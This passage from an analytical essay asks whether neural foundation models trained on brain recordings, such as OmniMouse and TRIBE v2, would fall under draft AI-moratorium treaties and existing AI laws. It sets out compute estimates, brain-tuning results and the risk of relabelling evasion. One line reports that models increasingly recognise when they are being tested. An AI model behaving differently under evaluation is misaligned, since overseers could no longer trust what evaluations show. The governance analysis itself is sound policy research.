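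The premise about models holds by definition for an emulation. For a network trained to predict recordings, it holds only for whatever affects the prediction score, and learning hardly affects that score. Suppose a synapse steadily doubles in strength over two hours of training. Its strength changes by at most 0.014 percent in any one second, which is far below the noise in a calcium recording. A network that infers the current strength from recent activity and treats it as constant could therefore become nearly perfect at one-second forecasts without containing any rule for how synapses change.

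A model can still learn new tasks after its weights are fixed. A language model, for example, can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, because its internal activity carries information about everything in the prompt so far. OmniMouse has too little context for this. Its window lasts two seconds, one of which it usually has to predict, and nothing carries over to the next window. The recordings also contain little learning to imitate. The mice in the OmniMouse data watched videos that had no consequences for them, and the International Brain Laboratory trains its mice on the wheel task before it records from them.

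The inheritance argument therefore fails for current models, and a larger network or more recordings of the same kind would not rescue it.

### A model trained on months of learning

The argument is stronger for a model that nobody seems to have built. Suppose a laboratory recorded the same animals for an hour a day over three months while they learned dozens of tasks, then trained a network to predict each day's activity and choices from all the earlier days. A synapse that doubled in strength as an animal learned would then matter a great deal to how well the network predicted. The network would need to represent how experience changes an animal, and a rule that worked across tasks would probably predict better than a separate memory of each task.

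Something similar has worked in simulation. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on the histories of artificial agents that were learning by trial and error. The transformer could then improve at new tasks of the same type by trial and error, without any change to its weights.

Doing this with animals would be hard, mainly because the network would have to connect events weeks apart. At OmniMouse's rate of six input tokens a second for each neuron, recording just 1,000 neurons for an hour a day over 90 days would produce almost two billion tokens, far more than a transformer normally handles at once. Researchers would have to compress the recordings heavily, and they might discard the slow changes that matter. They would also have to track the same cells for three months. Collecting enough data would be a smaller obstacle. On the same schedule, recording 7,000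 neurons at eight samples a second would yield about 18 billion neural tokens from each mouse, so eight mice would roughly match the OmniMouse dataset.

A network could predict a new mouse's progress on a task fairly well without having learned how to learn. Mice that train on the same task tend to improve along similar curves, so the network could memorise the typical curve. A better test would use a task that none of the recorded animals had seen. If the network controlled a simulated body, received rewards and got better at the task, it would have acquired some of the animals' ability to learn.

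At first, such a model would learn no better than a mouse. But someone who extracted the learning rule could run it with far more computing power and experience than any mouse has. The model would be closer to an emulation than today's twins are, and for the same reason it would be harder to defend as a harmless instrument.

### Whether brain data improves ordinary AI

Neural recordings could also matter to a pause by making existing AI systems more capable. Researchers have tried this with speech, text and images. The gains so far are mostly modest and can often be achieved with other data.

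In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters to predict functional MRI scans of eight people, taken while each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. This brain-tuning improved predictions of new scans by about 30 percent in the regions that process meaning for two of the models, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. The third, Whisper, showed no significant gain in those regions, and none of the three improved significantly in the primary auditory regions.

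Moussa and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary speech tasks, such as identifying words or the action requested in a spoken command, because predicting scans better is not in itself a useful ability. Brain-tuned models did better than the originals on every task except emotion recognition, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Training on shuffled scans that no longer matched the audio generally made the models worse, and further training on the audio alone changed little, so the matched scans did contribute to the improvement.

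However, text could provide the same benefit. Tuning Wav2vec2.0 on the internal features of Llama 2, a language model trained on text, produced slightly better results than brain-tuning on the two tasks that brain-tuning had helped most. Brain-tuning also helped larger speech models less, although its benefit rose with the amount of brain data. The scans plausibly supplied information about meaning that small speech models lack and that developers can get more cheaply from text.

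A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), tuned models on pooled scans from three people who had listened to many more stories. It reported that this improved predictions of brain activity by up to 50 percent. The tuned models also needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original models' best predictions. On two speech tasks, though, tuning on the pooled scans worked only as well as tuning on Llama 2's features.

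In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained text models to become worse at predicting brain scans while remaining about as good at predicting words. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did worse overall than controls trained with shuffled scans, though the results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent than those for BERT and Llama. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is important for linguistic competence. But scans of people reading reflect the grammar and meaning of the text, so training a model to discard whatever predicts the scans probably discards some grammar and meaning as well. The worse performance therefore doesn't show that the brain supplies anything a language model can't learn from text.

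In the same study, models tuned towards the brain beat the shuffled controls in every setting. A developer would care more about the comparison with the original, untuned model. The brain-tuned version did better in most settings, but the original did better in some. The largest model had about a billion parameters, so it's unclear whether brain-tuning would help a frontier system.

Toneva presents brain-tuning mainly as a way to make AI models more useful for studying the brain, and notes that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides. Toneva warns that a model can predict brain activity for trivial reasons. For example, a language model trained only on text could predict activity in auditory cortex because words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When Toneva's group removed the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict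 that activity.

With images, researchers have mostly sought robustness to noise and to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex and trained predictive models to strip the noise from the responses. They then trained an image classifier to treat two pictures as similar when the modelled neurons responded to them similarly, which made the classifier more robust. The study is also the clearest precedent for the worry about neural foundation models, because an early relative of the digital twin supplied part of the training signal for an ordinary vision network.

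Later experiments suggest that much of the benefit doesn't depend on real brain recordings. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used recordings from anaesthetised monkeys and found that shuffled recordings gave classification accuracy within 0.4 percent of that from real ones, though the real ones protected better against attacks. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, trained 24 network designs to classify photographs and predict human EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. Networks that predicted the EEG better tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. But the gains were modest, and shuffled or random signals also produced some. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaces the recordings with similarities between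 pictures, computed from their pixels. This improved robustness against many attacks, though not every type.

Mineault and colleagues include fine-tuning AI systems on brain data in their roadmap as a way to make them follow people's intentions and handle unfamiliar inputs. They prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and describe many of the proposals in this area as being at an early stage. The experiments on images roughly fit this preference, since the main gain was in robustness, but those on speech fit it less well, because better performance on language tasks is a capability gain, though a small one so far.

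### Brain models built on language models

Some neural foundation models do contain a system with broad abilities that their developers built in. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, Meta's successor to the TRIBE model of brain scans. A person in a scanner watches a film or listens to a story, and TRIBE v2 predicts the scan from the same film or story.

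Llama-3.2-3B first processes the words, Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0 the sound and V-JEPA 2 the video. d'Ascoli and colleagues keep these three pretrained networks frozen and record their internal features twice a second. A new eight-layer transformer combines the features over 100 seconds of material, and a final layer converts the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the brain's surface.

The team trained the new layers on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested the model on 695 others. In the cleanest dataset, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation for a typical individual's scan. The model also reproduced the results of classic experiments. Given pictures of faces and places, for example, it predicted activity in roughly the regions that respond to them in real brains. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the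 hours of training data, without a plateau.

TRIBE v2 can respond sensibly to a new sentence or film scene because the three borrowed networks already can. The layers trained on scans could not process a word or a picture without those networks, whereas Llama could still write text without the layers. They also took far less computation to train. Meta trained Llama-3.2-3B on up to nine trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training TRIBE v2's own layers took a day on one older graphics processor, which can perform at most about 10¹⁹ operations in that time, less than a ten-thousandth as many.

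Some of the model's weaknesses also come from how it uses its pretrained networks. To save memory, d'Ascoli and colleagues average V-JEPA 2's features over the whole picture, which discards information about where things are. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) therefore predicts that TRIBE v2 will lack the map of the visual field found in V1. It also predicts that the model will respond to motion in the right region, partly because V-JEPA 2 is a video model. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that such models depend on their pretrained networks and don't explain how receptors or circuits produce neural activity.

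Training on more scans would make TRIBE v2 better at predicting scans, but it would not extend Llama's abilities, because Llama's weights don't change. TRIBE v2 as a whole also represents the brain as a passive observer that produces no behaviour. A brain-tuned language model is a different kind of hybrid, because its developers do change the language model's weights. The result is still a language model, with whatever abilities it had before and perhaps a few more.

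### Do partial emulations help AI developers?

Brain research might also speed up AI even if no neural foundation model becomes a general learner. Some people who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction oppose emulation research for this reason, though they think a finished emulation of a person would be very valuable.

They argue that the research will advance unevenly because some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others. Long before anyone can emulate a person, researchers will be able to emulate pieces, such as a circuit in the cortex or the rule by which certain synapses change. AI companies are well equipped to use such pieces. If an emulation project stalls partway, as most probably would, it will have helped AI developers without producing the emulation that was supposed to justify the risk. Copying a brain without a theory of how it works would not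 solve the problem, since tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small part of one. Secrecy would also be unlikely to last for the many years such a project would take.

In their view, machine learning makes this worse. Researchers will be tempted to train a network to fill in for missing measurements, and it's easier to train for useful behaviour than for behaviour that is human in the right way. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then become less human as its artificial learning rules took over. Proponents value emulation because a copied person would start out with human values, and every trained substitute for a missing part weakens that reason. The objection applies directly to neural foundation models, which are among the most obvious tools for filling such gaps.

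The critics accept that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and they think ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous pieces soon. They criticize only research that aims at emulation and makes real progress towards it. A digital twin that predicts one second of a mouse's visual activity would give an AI company little it doesn't already have.

A rough 2026 estimate supports the opposite conclusion, that the effect on AI is negligible. By its classification, two of 20 major innovations in deep learning drew heavily on neuroscience (the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network), five drew on it weakly, and 13, including backpropagation and the transformer, did not draw on it at all. Based on this and on research spending, the estimate puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at about 3 percent, with a range of 1 to 10 percent. An extra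 $100 million for emulation research would equal about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Three percent of 7 percent of a year is about 0.8 days, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day, or by four days at the upper end.

The classification depends on judgement, and a single large discovery could make the historical average a poor guide. To allow for this, the estimate includes a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years. The expected gain is therefore one year per decade, or 10 percent, which is the top of the estimate's range. The estimate can't settle the dispute, because the critics are worried about what a nearly successful emulation project would reveal, and no project has yet come that close.

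The estimate also assumes that AI companies continue to spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research. A moratorium would stop most of that work, so an exempt field that had supplied 3 percent of progress might supply most of what remained. But at 3 percent of the former pace, a decade of exempt research would advance AI only as much as three or four months of research did before the moratorium. At 10 percent, a decade would advance it as much as one year did.

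Those figures assume that the exempt field keeps its current size and aims, which it might not. Flourish, a company that reportedly has about $500 million in funding, already wants to collect brain data to find the brain's core algorithm. A halt on other AI research would give more developers a reason to do the same.

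## How pause proposals and AI laws would classify these models

No government has adopted a moratorium on advanced AI, so only drafts show how one might treat neural foundation models. The most detailed draft comes from MIRI, whose leaders hope that enhanced or emulated humans will one day solve the alignment problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join.

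The treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ total FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the upper limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

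### What counts as AI, and what could be exempt

The treaty's definition of AI covers any computational system that "performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", as well as systems that can learn from experience and improve. A network that adjusts its parameters to better predict neural activity probably qualifies. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad, since it shouldn't cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers or image recognition. A digital twin of visual cortex seems closer to image recognition than to a chatbot, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the treaty would cover one.

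The definition fits a finished brain emulation better than a digital twin. An emulated person would think, plan and learn, and the definition has no exception for a system that gained these abilities by copying a brain. The treaty also forbids artificial superintelligence "by any means" and defines it as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A greatly enhanced emulated person might meet that definition too. To leave room for the strategy that Soares and Yudkowsky favour, a moratorium would need an exception for brain emulations.

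Narrow systems are not automatically exempt from the training limits. The treaty's technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carveout can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the monitored range. A decoder for a paralysed patient's implant could plausibly count as medical technology. A twin that helps scientists study mouse vision would have to qualify as another safe activity, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

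Approval matters because monitoring would be a heavy burden for a neuroscience laboratory. Before a monitored run, the developer must hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing. The officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. Recordings from people would raise privacy problems, though the treaty requires access controls and protection against copying. The version on the book's website is more lenient, since a run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time.

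### How much computing the models take

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a first estimate for OmniMouse. With 300 million parameters and 150 billion tokens, one pass through the data takes

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

It would take about 37 times as much to reach the monitored range and about 3,700 times as much to reach the prohibited one.

This figure is probably too high for a single pass, because OmniMouse, like POYO, condenses its input before most of its parameters process it. A two-second training example holds about 65,000 samples, but Willeke and colleagues designed the main stack to receive a fixed 4,096 tokens. With 348 million shared parameters, the rule gives about 8.6 × 10¹² FLOP per example. The dataset contains roughly 2.3 million such examples, so one pass takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Attention and the final prediction layers add to this,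 but probably not enough to reach the first estimate.

Training involves many passes, however. Willeke and colleagues trained for at least 250,000 steps, and the total depends on how many examples the network processed at each step. The largest version used up to 80 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the treaty takes as its unit of computing capacity. These are the totals for different batch sizes:

| Examples per step | On each of 80 chips | Total training FLOP |
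|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 960 | 12 | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| 4,700 | about 59 | 10²² |

OmniMouse would have had to go through its training data about 500 times to reach the monitored range. That seems unlikely but was possible with the hardware, since 80 H100s running at half their peak speed can perform 10²² operations in about three days. OmniMouse is therefore probably in the unregulated range, though perhaps below the monitored range by a factor of ten or less. It is far below the prohibited range, which the same chips would need almost ten months to reach.

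The total also depends on what counts as one run. Willeke and colleagues saved a copy of the network every 20,000 steps and trained each copy for another 10,000, which increases the number of steps by nearly half. They also trained networks of several sizes on several collections of recordings. The treaty's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so an inspector might count some of these experiments as a single run.

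Two reasonable estimates of the compute used to train NDT3, the decoder for monkeys and people with implants, are far apart. Its largest version has 350 million parameters and its dataset has about a billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb, one pass through the data takes 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the largest run took 20,000 GPU-hours. If the chips had been H100s working at half their peak speed, they would have performed 3.6 × 10²² operations, equivalent to about 17,000 passes and enough to put the model in the monitored range. The true total was probably much lower, because chips often wait for data or for one another, but it can't be calculated from GPU-hours alone.

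TRIBE v2, Meta's model of human brain scans, is easier to classify. Training its own layers took at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training the Llama model it relies on took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside the monitored range, but that model already exists and TRIBE v2 uses it unchanged. A team training a new language model of that size for a brain model would need approval, even though most of the training would have nothing to do with brains.

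The limits would matter more for a model of a whole brain. Two hours of recordings from all 70 million neurons in a mouse, at eight samples a second, would produce about four trillion neural tokens. By the simple rule, one training pass through that data would take 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for a network with 300 million parameters, 2.4 × 10²³ for one with 10 billion, and 2.4 × 10²⁴ for one with 100 billion. Condensing the data as OmniMouse does would lower all three figures, but the treaty could still begin to restrict neural foundation models at about the point they became most useful for emulation.

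### The chips are easier to regulate than the models

Some laboratories would come under supervision long before their models reached 10²² FLOP. The treaty requires governments to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors can check how people use the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Together they cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

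The 80 chips used to train the largest OmniMouse are five times this limit. Willeke and colleagues trained their smaller models on as few as eight chips, but these were part of Marlowe, a Stanford supercomputer. The treaty counts chips in the same place or on the same fast network as one cluster, and lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. Even a small neuroscience job on Marlowe would therefore run under supervision, although the training would not need approval.

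Most laboratories could avoid this by using a few chips of their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week under favourable conditions, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A laboratory with eight H100s could train a model like POSSM, the 8-million-parameter decoder, without telling anyone. The chip rules would mostly affect the large scaling studies, which provide the evidence about how these models behave as they grow.

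### Limits on research

A limit on computing alone would let developers make more capable models by improving their methods, so the treaty also restricts research. Article VIII covers research on training general-purpose AI in ways that would significantly raise its capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading dangerous training across unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, including scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, is still allowed if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

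This is the closest the treaty comes to a general exemption for neural foundation models. It would protect most work on digital twins and decoders, whose results concern particular animals and patients. The difficult cases are methods that also work elsewhere, such as OmniMouse's record-setting training method.

Willeke and colleagues developed that method because OmniMouse has so many neuron-specific parameters. Each batch comes from a single recording session, so a chip can keep the parameters for its own sessions and share only the common ones with other chips. Each chip adjusts its own parameters while the chips exchange updates to the common ones, so little time is wasted. The method was one of a long series of improvements in the language-model contest, where it set the 22nd record.

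A single record of this kind probably doesn't "dramatically reduce" the computing that general AI needs. But Scher and colleagues also worry about what they call the "fast grind", the accumulation of many ordinary improvements. If the treaty's officials restricted every contribution to it, they would have to restrict some neuroscience engineering, but restricting only dramatic advances would let the grind continue. Brain-tuning raises a similar problem, since fine-tuning a language model on brain scans takes very little computing but aims to improve a general system.

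Monitored runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Language-model developers under a moratorium might manage with established methods, but neuroscientists are still working out how to represent neurons, combine recordings and choose what to hide during training. A large neuroscience run that tested a new way to do any of these would need official approval for the technique as well as the run.

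The commentary on Article VIII leaves open the possibility of restricting other approaches to AI, including "connectomics, brain-inspired AI", if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, supplies some of the main data for emulation. The passage imposes no restriction now and doesn't mention models trained on neural recordings, but it shows that the treaty's drafters don't assume brain research is harmless. The officials who set the boundaries of restricted research could act quickly, because an emergency change takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days before it needs the council's approval.

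### European and American definitions

Existing laws are meant to manage advanced AI rather than stop it, but people drafting a moratorium might borrow their definitions. Most of these definitions combine a compute threshold with a test of how general the model is.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | Significant generality |
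| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Must be a general-purpose model |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | Broad data, general output, many tasks |
| US executive order of 2023, reporting | 10²⁶ operations | None in the interim threshold |
| The same order, biological models | 10²³ operations | Mainly biological sequence data |

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. OmniMouse was trained with less compute than that and produces none of these outputs. A decoder that turned a patient's brain activity into text would generate language, but its task would resemble speech transcription,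 which the guidelines give as an example of a task too narrow to make a model general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines also consider models of weather and other physical systems too narrow.

The AI Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. This would exempt many neural foundation models even without the generality test. Because the exemption depends on purpose, it would end if a company turned a research decoder into a medical product. Medical device rules would then apply to the product, as would, probably, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because of its effects on patients.

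California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "foundation models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Neural foundation models don't fit this definition, despite the shared name. Training OmniMouse on data from a thousand more mice, for example, wouldn't make it general in that sense. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

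Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a moratorium. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None had become law by early December 2026.

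The FRONTIER Act draws the boundary differently. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July set duties according to the developer's size. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it focused on only a handful of companies. Such a rule would leave out university laboratories and most neuroscience companies, whatever they built. It would cover Meta because of its general AI models, not because of TRIBE v2. The drawback for a moratorium is that a small developer could train something dangerous as methods improved.

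President Biden's 2023 executive order is the clearest precedent for treating one scientific field differently. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data because such models might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

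The lower threshold would not have applied to OmniMouse. Neural recordings are biological and come in sequence, but "biological sequence data" normally means DNA, RNA and proteins. The precedent also favors stricter rules over an exemption, since the order set a threshold a thousand times lower for one type of data. It does show that a regulator can write a threshold for one kind of data, and that scientific models can grow large enough to need one. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP. Without a carveout, MIRI's treaty would prohibit a similar run.

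None of the European, Californian or 2023 federal definitions mentions neuroscience models. The AI Act's introductory text mentions "machine-brain interfaces", but as technology that could make manipulating people easier. Today's neural foundation models fall outside all three sets of rules because they are small or narrow, and no legislature has had to decide whether models trained on brain activity should be treated differently.

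### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict over time, because developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth. If a threshold stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, then after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, a training run just below it will match the capability that initially required 10²⁶ FLOP.

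Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. They argue that a treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as training. Their calculations assume mid-2025 methods, and they warn that if an agreement came later, models at the same thresholds would be more capable.

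New evidence suggests the thresholds were already becoming less useful in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computing may still be the most important resource for research. A model can therefore be among the world's most capable and still fall below California's threshold for a frontier model. Europe's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of that level, so it could still apply.

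*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing, because unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. The worry doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in a week, would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP after about five years. At threefold, it would take a little over eight years. These projections may be too pessimistic, since some improvements help large models more than small ones, and a ban on research would slow progress if governments could enforce it.

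Officials could respond by lowering the thresholds, as MIRI's treaty allows. Better methods for training language models would make a given amount of computing more dangerous in general AI, so lowering the thresholds would keep the limit on general AI roughly constant. But it would also gradually bring in scientific models that hadn't changed, such as OmniMouse. If the monitored threshold fell threefold each year, it would reach OmniMouse's simple one-pass estimate in a little over three years. If it fell sixfold each year, it would take two years.

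Developers have begun to look for measures that track capability more closely. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are discussing limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before it is trained to do useful work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies account for the computing they spend on capabilities research. OmniMouse can't predict text, so a limit on text loss wouldn't apply to it, even without an exemption. A brain-tuned language model would still have a text loss, so the limit would apply to it as to any other language model.

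## Which rule would fit, tested on hard cases

The drafters of a moratorium would have to choose deliberately whether to exempt or include neural foundation models, which the drafters of existing laws did not have to do. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for either choice, so anyone comparing the two cases has to assemble them from claims that people have defended separately, plus a few that nobody seems to have defended.

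### The case for an exemption

The argument for an exemption has three premises: a pause targets systems with broad competence, neural foundation models output only neural activity and behaviour, and their progress depends on brain recordings, which are slow to collect and hard to hide. If all three are true, an exemption does very little to undermine the purpose of a pause.

Scher and colleagues defend the premise about broad competence. They would rather limit what models can do than how much computing they take, and their draft treaty encourages narrow applications. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a six-part definition of general-purpose AI that can be used to check the premise against OmniMouse. The parts are large scale, ability at a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems,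 high performance and potentially high impact. OmniMouse arguably has two or three of these, since it learns mainly by filling in hidden data and other researchers can build on it. It lacks the variety because all its tasks concern one part of a mouse's brain and a few movements.

However, nobody can reliably measure broad competence. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators cannot currently put an upper bound on a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise tests. A moratorium therefore has to restrict what tends to produce competence, such as computing and research on training methods, and neural foundation models involve both. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) also objects that a general model has so many uses, with so little in common, that rules aimed at the model itself tend to be broad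 but shallow. This objection matters less for a moratorium, which has the same aim for every general model.

The premise about outputs describes OmniMouse accurately, but nobody appears to have used it to argue for an exemption. Its weak point is the word "behaviour", which includes speech and typing as well as running. A network that predicts a programmer's next keystroke from brain activity and earlier keystrokes would output only behaviour, but with enough typing to learn from, it would become a language model that writes code. The premise therefore holds for mice, but it holds for people only if a rule lists the permitted measurements.

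Willeke and colleagues argue that recordings limit progress, and the NDT3 and session-selection studies support this with evidence about how much recordings vary. Inspectors could plausibly see the recording happen, since it takes surgery, animals and microscopes, but no one appears to have argued for this claim.

Copying a dataset is much harder to detect than collecting one. Willeke and colleagues promised to release theirs publicly within six months, after which anyone could train on it without needing mice. Models can also produce extra training data. Huang and colleagues had too few recordings paired with video to train their reconstruction network well, so they had digital twins predict the neurons' responses to more clips and trained on those predictions too. They tested the network only on 178 measured responses. Such predictions can help a decoder, but they can't replace recordings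 for someone who wants a more accurate twin, because they contain nothing about the neurons that the twins hadn't already learned from real recordings. The premise is therefore fairly strong for models of neurons, but weaker for hybrids, which can also improve by using a better language or video model.

### The case for inclusion

The argument against an exemption is that code, chips and staff can move easily between neuroscience and ordinary AI, and that prediction error still falls as the data grow. An exemption would also let AI developers avoid the moratorium by labelling their work as neuroscience.

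Nobody seems to have made the argument about interchangeable resources for neural foundation models, but there is evidence for it. In a 2025 study cited by Scher, Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The largest OmniMouse model used up to 80 H100s. A well-equipped neuroscience laboratory could therefore discover training methods that matter for language models, and the method developed for OmniMouse is a small example.

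However, this argument applies equally to weather and protein research, so it supports a rule on training methods for every field rather than a special rule for brain data. Scher reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A neuroscience laboratory might therefore find a promising method but be unable to confirm that it works for frontier AI. Staff in neuroscience and AI are also only partly interchangeable, since few AI engineers can implant an electrode.

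Willeke and colleagues defend the claim about falling error. They also suggest that richer data might bring new abilities, but they base this only on an analogy with language models.

Scher (2025) defends the worry about relabelling in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty. Scher imagines former employees of an AI company who now say that their start-up makes a permitted product. Inspectors would have to check whether this is true, and Scher calls verifying a research ban "pretty tough". The treaty would allow auditors to work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

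Companies could try to relabel prohibited work to fit any exemption, including the treaty's exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A company pretending to do neuroscience would also need brain recordings, and inspectors could ask to see the animals they came from. But these checks work only if the exemption depends on something harder to fake than a statement of purpose.

### What the scaling results can settle

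OmniMouse's plateau suggests that more computing power alone brings little improvement with today's recordings. A compute ceiling somewhat above OmniMouse's training run would therefore do little to hinder neuroscientists for now.

The plateau doesn't show how a larger network would perform with richer recordings. If larger networks began to improve performance again as the data grew, OmniMouse would still be the same kind of system.

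The scaling curves also don't measure the range of tasks a model can do. A digital twin that predicted everything predictable about every neuron in a mouse's visual cortex would have the lowest possible error, but it still couldn't answer a question or plan a journey. A chess program can likewise improve for years with more computing and still only play chess. Renewed gains from size therefore wouldn't show that neural foundation models had become general learners, and the present plateau doesn't rule out that they could.

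The curves help predict how much computing laboratories will want. If larger networks start to give better results, neuroscientists will ask for bigger training runs and an exemption will cover more chips. This is a good reason to watch model size, but finding out whether a model has become more general requires testing it on tasks outside neuroscience.

### Five possible rules

The simplest rule would exempt any model whose developer declares a neuroscientific purpose. Inspectors could review research plans in advance, interview the staff and compare the stated aims with what the laboratory publishes. Scher thinks software could make such reviews much faster than those ethics boards now conduct. But a developer could very easily make a false declaration, and even if the declaration is honest, someone else could use the finished model for another purpose.

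A rule based on training data would exempt models that learn from brain recordings. To enforce it, inspectors would need proof of which data a model was trained on. Researchers have proposed methods for providing that proof, but Scher says the methods need more work before anyone can rely on them. Inspectors would also have to compare the training files with the raw output of the microscope or electrodes, because someone could disguise text as a table of spike counts.

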